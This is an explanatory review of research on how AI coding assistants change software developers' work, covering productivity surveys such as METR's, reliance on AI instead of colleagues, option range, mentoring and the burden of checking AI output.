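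At companies, too, AI seems to have shifted work slightly towards coding. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, analysed the descriptions of about 17 million Jira tasks at 500 firms. Before AI, 54 percent of a worker's tasks involved coding that needed little knowledge of the company. After firms adopted Copilot or the editor Cursor, the share rose by one percentage point. The change is tiny, but it does not support the hope that faster coding frees engineers for planning and strategy. The analysis did not cover background agents.

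Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider changes in software development rather than to agents making developers careless.

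However, the comparison does not fully rule out AI as a cause, because hidden AI use in the other repositories could be contributing to the wider trend.

Awan found no drop in coding effort, and testing improved slightly on all three measures. Pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent longer after developers adopted agents. Longer descriptions could help reviewers, but agents produce text easily, and a description's length does not show whether its author understands the change.

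### Code counts and the range of options

None of these counts shows whether developers considered more options. Suppose the engineer at the online shop tests five fixes for the slow page and submits the best one, while a colleague with a similar problem accepts the assistant's first suggestion. The records show one pull request from each, and the colleague's may well contain more code.

Higher counts can also come from working longer on a single option. Ten commits may be ten revisions of the same database index, and an agent can produce thousands of lines without trying a second approach. Exposure to more programming languages comes a little closer to measuring range, but a developer might use each new language for a different task and consider only one solution for each.

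Abandoned code in a repository does not reliably show which options people rejected. Repositories contain only what someone saves and shares, and an abandoned change may be a failed attempt at the final solution rather than an alternative to it. If an engineer asks an assistant for five fixes and dismisses four after reading them, the repository will not contain those four. Researchers would have to read her conversation with the assistant or ask her what she considered.

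## What workers report in surveys, diaries and interviews

Workers can describe things that code repositories do not record, such as the four fixes an engineer read and dismissed, or a question she asked an assistant instead of a colleague. They are less reliable about quantities, as the developers' estimates in METR's first trial showed. Their accounts of how they use an assistant are therefore better evidence than their estimates of how much it helps.

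### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR has continued to ask for such estimates because surveys are cheap and can cover questions that trials can't. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months and used coding agents for seven months. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more value people were producing, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

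Both answers can be accurate for the same person. In a made-up example, an engineer spends four days a week on important work and one day building dashboards. A day of important work done by hand has a value of 1.

| A week with AI | Days spent | Days needed by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important work | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Dashboards | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 7 |

She has done 15 days' work in five, so her speed gain is threefold. But without AI she would not have spent nine days on dashboards worth so little. She would have spent all five days on important work and produced a value of 5 instead of 7, so her value gain is 7/5, or 1.4. METR had expected the value gain to be smaller than the speed gain, but it can also be larger if AI makes possible a valuable task that nobody could have done by hand.

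The range from 1.4 to 2 shows how much the answer depends on the question, and is not a confidence interval. METR asked how many months people would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and also what fraction of that value they would have delivered. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. The third question asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected larger numbers here because splitting work between people has costs, but the numbers were not clearly larger.

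About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so those with strong feelings about AI could easily dominate the sample. METR staff and their contacts replied at a much higher rate, and METR staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. The staff may have lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. METR weakly favours this explanation, which would mean that other people's answers were too high. But the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

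METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents have. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected this person was producing more output but not much more value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

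Survey estimates of AI's benefits generally exceed estimates from field experiments. Better tools could explain some of the difference, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. METR's respondents also thought their gains had grown. Their median estimate of the value gain was 1.3 times for March 2025, which they recalled a year later, and 2 times for March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

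The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that people believe their own answers. METR considers this weak evidence because some people offered more than their entire pay, a language model estimated the salaries, and employees have little reason to pay for value that goes mostly to their employer. METR still considers average gains as high as those in the survey plausible, but thinks people might have given lower figures if they had thought about the question for longer.

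Developers in smaller surveys also say that AI speeds up their work. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), all 22 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms who used AI for work projects agreed that it sped up development, although they rated its suggestions as only moderately or somewhat reliable. This group may exclude developers who stopped using AI because they found it slowed them down.

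### Questions for AI and questions for colleagues

In *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2026), Marie Salomon and five other researchers studied what developers ask AI and what they ask each other. They followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 days and collected 834 responses to short questions, some during work and some at the end of the day. They then interviewed 22 of them and surveyed 131 other developers to see whether the patterns held more widely. The short questions avoid one weakness of METR's survey, since people describing an interruption they have just had don't need to remember a whole month or imagine working without AI.

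The Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* gives the main results of a survey of 131 developers. Of these, 51 percent said they now asked AI for technical help that they would once have sought from a person, and 62 percent found AI easier to ask because they didn't have to fear embarrassment. Fear of judgement may therefore matter more for such questions than it did in the brainstorming experiments.

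| What developers want | Whom they turn to | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| How to implement an algorithm | AI | 71% |
| Help breaking down a task | AI | 60% |
| A range of options | AI | 59% |
| Clarification of business logic or requirements | Colleagues | 65% |
| How someone did something before | Colleagues | 50% |

If 71 percent of developers ask AI about algorithms and 65 percent ask colleagues about business logic, at least 36 percent do both. This division between AI and colleagues fits the example of the slow order page, where only the colleague remembered last year's trouble with the index.

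If half of developers take some of their questions elsewhere, their colleagues should have fewer interruptions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Responses collected during work suggested fewer interruptions and smoother concentration. In the larger survey, only 28 percent agreed that interruptions had fallen, while 32 percent disagreed and 40 percent were neutral. Developers on teams that had fully built AI into their work were more likely to report a fall (p = 0.03). The researchers' published data, *Dataset For: From Disruptions to Discussions* (2025), describe the regressions as exploratory, so this result is tentative and worth investigating further.

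The benefit may also go to people who don't notice it. When a junior developer asks an assistant about an algorithm, the senior colleague who would have answered avoids an interruption but has no way of knowing it. That colleague may also be getting more requests to review code, which could make the drop in questions easy to miss.

### One answer or several

Developers in *From Disruptions to Discussions* complained that AI tends to give a single consolidated answer, while colleagues offer several points of view. Yet 59 percent of those surveyed turned to AI for help brainstorming options. Other developers say AI has shown them alternatives they would have missed.

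For *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals from four companies in February 2026. One technical lead described asking AI for a list of possible solutions, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, to find "options that we haven't even considered yet". The same person also said that AI "doesn't let things flow like they did before". Some participants said that ideas from AI "arrive already formed", which left them less room to develop their own.

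The evidence of wider exposure from software design is modest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, asked 65 practitioners what benefits they got from language models:

| Benefit named | People (of 65) |
|---|---|
| A better way to search for design knowledge | 25 |
| Early detection of design flaws | 22 |
| Help with choosing technologies | 9 |
| A shared understanding of terms | 7 |

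Help with choosing technologies is the benefit closest to a wider range of options, because it included learning about alternatives to familiar or outdated tools. One participant said that a language model had helped many people at a company with very old technology choose replacements. Some practitioners also valued innovative ideas, though one added that "they are rare". People wrote these answers in their own words, so more than nine might have agreed if the researchers had asked directly whether AI helped them consider other technologies.

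The seven practitioners with less than a year of experience most often named innovative ideas as a benefit, perhaps because more of the suggestions are new to a beginner. If a model suggests five ways to speed up the order page, an experienced engineer has probably seen them all before, while a new engineer may learn about three of them and so consider more options than she would have alone.

The range of options developers get also depends on what they ask for. Wang and colleagues examined 376 design tasks in 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Developers began 32 percent of the tasks by asking about a concept, 30 percent by asking for code, 24 percent by asking for a design solution and 14 percent by asking ChatGPT to check an existing design. Even a request for a design solution may be for only one. A developer who asks how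 to build something will usually get one way to do it, and has to ask separately for alternatives.

Several answers from an assistant may all reflect one point of view. Suppose the engineer asks an assistant for five fixes and gets five changes to the database, then asks three colleagues for one suggestion each. A database specialist recommends an index, and a web developer suggests loading fewer orders at a time. Someone from customer support says most people open the page only to check where their parcel is, so it could show the latest delivery first and load everything else later. The assistant gave her more options, but her colleagues' suggestions depend on different ideas about the problem, so they are less correlated in the best-of-n model.

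A worker can truthfully say that AI gives her a wider range of options than working alone, and also that it offers fewer perspectives than her colleagues do. Which comparison matters depends on what she would have done without the assistant. She probably gains options if it replaces ten minutes of thinking by herself, but she may lose some of the most useful ones if it replaces a conversation with three people.

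Developers seem to use AI less for help like the customer support suggestion, which changed the question. Participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study rarely mentioned using it to identify what users needed or to decide which problem to solve. However, most of them were developers and testers, whose jobs may not include much of that work.

More options can also become a burden. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 software professionals from 26 countries, one person complained that different AI tools gave conflicting advice about the best method. Another said that the choices AI presented "grow exponentially", and that each required more analysis and testing. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the most common complaint was lengthy output, which 32 of the 65 practitioners mentioned. People who stop reading a long answer partway through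 don't benefit from any options near its end.

Some developers in these studies feel that AI exposes them to more alternatives, while others feel it narrows their thinking. The studies don't show which experience is more common, and none of them counted the options people considered.

### Whether colleagues talk less

Some of the same researchers had found signs that students were talking less with one another. In *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration*, Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) studied a third-year software engineering course in which pairs built three versions of a system over 12 weeks. The course did not limit AI use. Of the 349 students who answered a survey, 84 percent had used AI, and the researchers interviewed 24 of these users.

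The students often asked AI before they asked their partner, and worked together less directly as a result. They also got instant code reviews from AI without involving their partner. Many started writing code sooner and spent less time on requirements and design, when a pair would normally compare ideas. Sometimes, though, a suggestion from AI gave the pair something to discuss.

A student's partner usually has no more experience with the project than the student does. Professional developers often ask colleagues about business logic or the history of the code, but a new project has little of either. AI would therefore plausibly replace more conversation in a student pair than in a long-standing team. But the researchers interviewed only students who had used AI, so they had no comparison group.

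Some participants also told Ribeiro and colleagues that coworkers had less contact with each other. An intern said that asking AI instead of colleagues had made the work mostly solitary. A test team leader with 14 years of experience said people shared less knowledge about code than they used to. Another intern saw a benefit for the team, because basic questions no longer took up busier colleagues' time. The researchers inferred the effects on teams from these individual accounts and did not observe the teams at work.

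A much larger survey found little change in communication. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 415 software practitioners, most of them with more than five years of experience. On each of four questions about communication, two about meetings and two about email, over 70 percent of frequent AI users reported no change. Informal questions could still have fallen a lot, because a developer who now asks an assistant instead of a teammate could have as many meetings and emails as before.

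Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of one software organisation in early 2023 and again in 2025 for *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*. Just after the release of ChatGPT, the study's 15 participants imagined that AI would coordinate projects, track progress and reduce friction between people. Two years later they used it mainly to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation. Communication was still fragile, and the organisation still had trouble holding people accountable for their performance.

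These reports suggest that workers are taking routine technical questions to AI while meetings continue much as before. *From Disruptions to Discussions* adds that the remaining conversations are more often about clarifying requirements, reasoning together and weighing alternatives. Colleagues may now have more of these discussions, or they may have the same number as before and fewer conversations about technical details. Suppose two teammates used to have ten conversations a week, six about technical details and four about requirements. If AI replaces five of the technical conversations, requirements go from 40 to 80 percent of the total even though the teammates discuss them no more often.

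To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to count conversations of each kind before and after a team adopts AI. Collaboration on GitHub fell after Copilot launched, which supports the idea that some contact has disappeared, at least among open-source developers. None of the interview studies or surveys shows an increase in deeper discussions.

Some people say that individual conversations have improved. One of the Italian developers found discussions with colleagues more effective after first exploring an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT or Copilot. Similarly, students in the hybrid brainstorming groups did better by working alone before they met. The engineer at the online shop could ask an assistant to explain indexes, then spend all ten minutes with her colleague discussing what happened last year.

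Teams also use AI during group discussions. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' participants described group chats in which someone stops the discussion to ask ChatGPT. Other teams write prompts together. The AI's answer could give everyone a proposal to criticise, but it could also end the discussion too soon. A participant in de Souza Santos and colleagues' survey said that AI-supported brainstorming produced trivial replies, "often killing the discussion and interaction between people", and that the discussion was then hard to restart. Which of these happens may depend on whether people have shared their own ideas before they see the AI's.

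### Lost mentoring, extra checking and higher expectations

When an inexperienced developer asks a colleague a question, the colleague may answer a more important one that the developer did not know to ask. Participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study worried that this kind of mentoring had weakened. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, one respondent feared that junior developers would take much longer to reach the level of people with ten or more years of experience. Developers in *From Disruptions to Discussions* still wanted mentorship and social contact from colleagues.

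AI can also help people learn. Several of Ribeiro and colleagues' participants used it as a tutor, and one said it helped them learn new topics faster. In Wang and colleagues' survey, practitioners described using language models to understand the design of projects they had just joined. So a junior developer might learn more about programming languages from AI and less about how experienced colleagues make decisions. None of these studies tested anyone's skills, and the people who worry most about junior developers are often not junior themselves. In Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar Python library, people with an assistant scored lower on a quiz, but the trial lasted less than a day, so it could not show effects over a career.

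Mentoring takes up senior colleagues' time, which is one reason it may disappear without anyone deciding to end it. A developer who asks AI instead gets a faster answer, and the senior colleague avoids an interruption. The company may not notice the loss until years later, when it needs another person who knows the system well. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends that managers schedule time for mentoring and require a second person's view on complex decisions. This seems sensible, though the study did not test it.

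Workers complain more consistently about checking AI output. De Souza Santos and colleagues found that 58 of their 121 respondents described their technical work as shifting from writing code towards verifying and correcting it. One reviewed AI code that looked correct but contained subtle errors and slow database queries, and spent longer on the review than it would have taken to write the feature from scratch. Only 13 people reported no difficult experience with using or adapting to AI. However, the researchers asked people to describe any experiences in which AI made their work harder, so the answers are better evidence of the kinds of difficulty people have than of how often they have them.

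Afroz and colleagues asked more neutral questions, and 84 percent of frequent AI users still said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. In the same group, 73 percent said they changed more lines of code per day, and a quarter were doing more reviews, compared with a tenth of people who used AI less. One participant said AI could do 70 percent of a job in a few minutes, but the last 30 percent took nearly as long as the whole job had before, because the code needed such thorough review.

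Some of this work falls on people who did not choose to use AI. One respondent described colleagues who saved time by generating code and documents that others then had to spend far longer correcting. In a survey about how much time AI saves each person, the first group would report their gain, but the second group would report their loss only if they connected it with AI. This is another reason individual reports of time saved can add up to more than a team gains.

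Workers also say that their employers expect more. One respondent to de Souza Santos and colleagues' survey said that managers now assigned more work with less time to do it, because they assumed AI made everything faster. Another felt that the pressure to produce left too little time to learn new concepts in depth. Xiao and colleagues found that efficiency had become a norm within the organisation they followed. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, exhaustion was about as common among frequent AI users as among others, which gives no sign that faster tools had made work less tiring.

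Higher expectations can use up the time AI saves, leaving none to improve the work. If the engineer's manager gives her an hour instead of an afternoon to fix the order page, she may finish sooner than she would have without an assistant, but she will have no time to compare five fixes, test them over several rounds or ask her colleague what happened last year.
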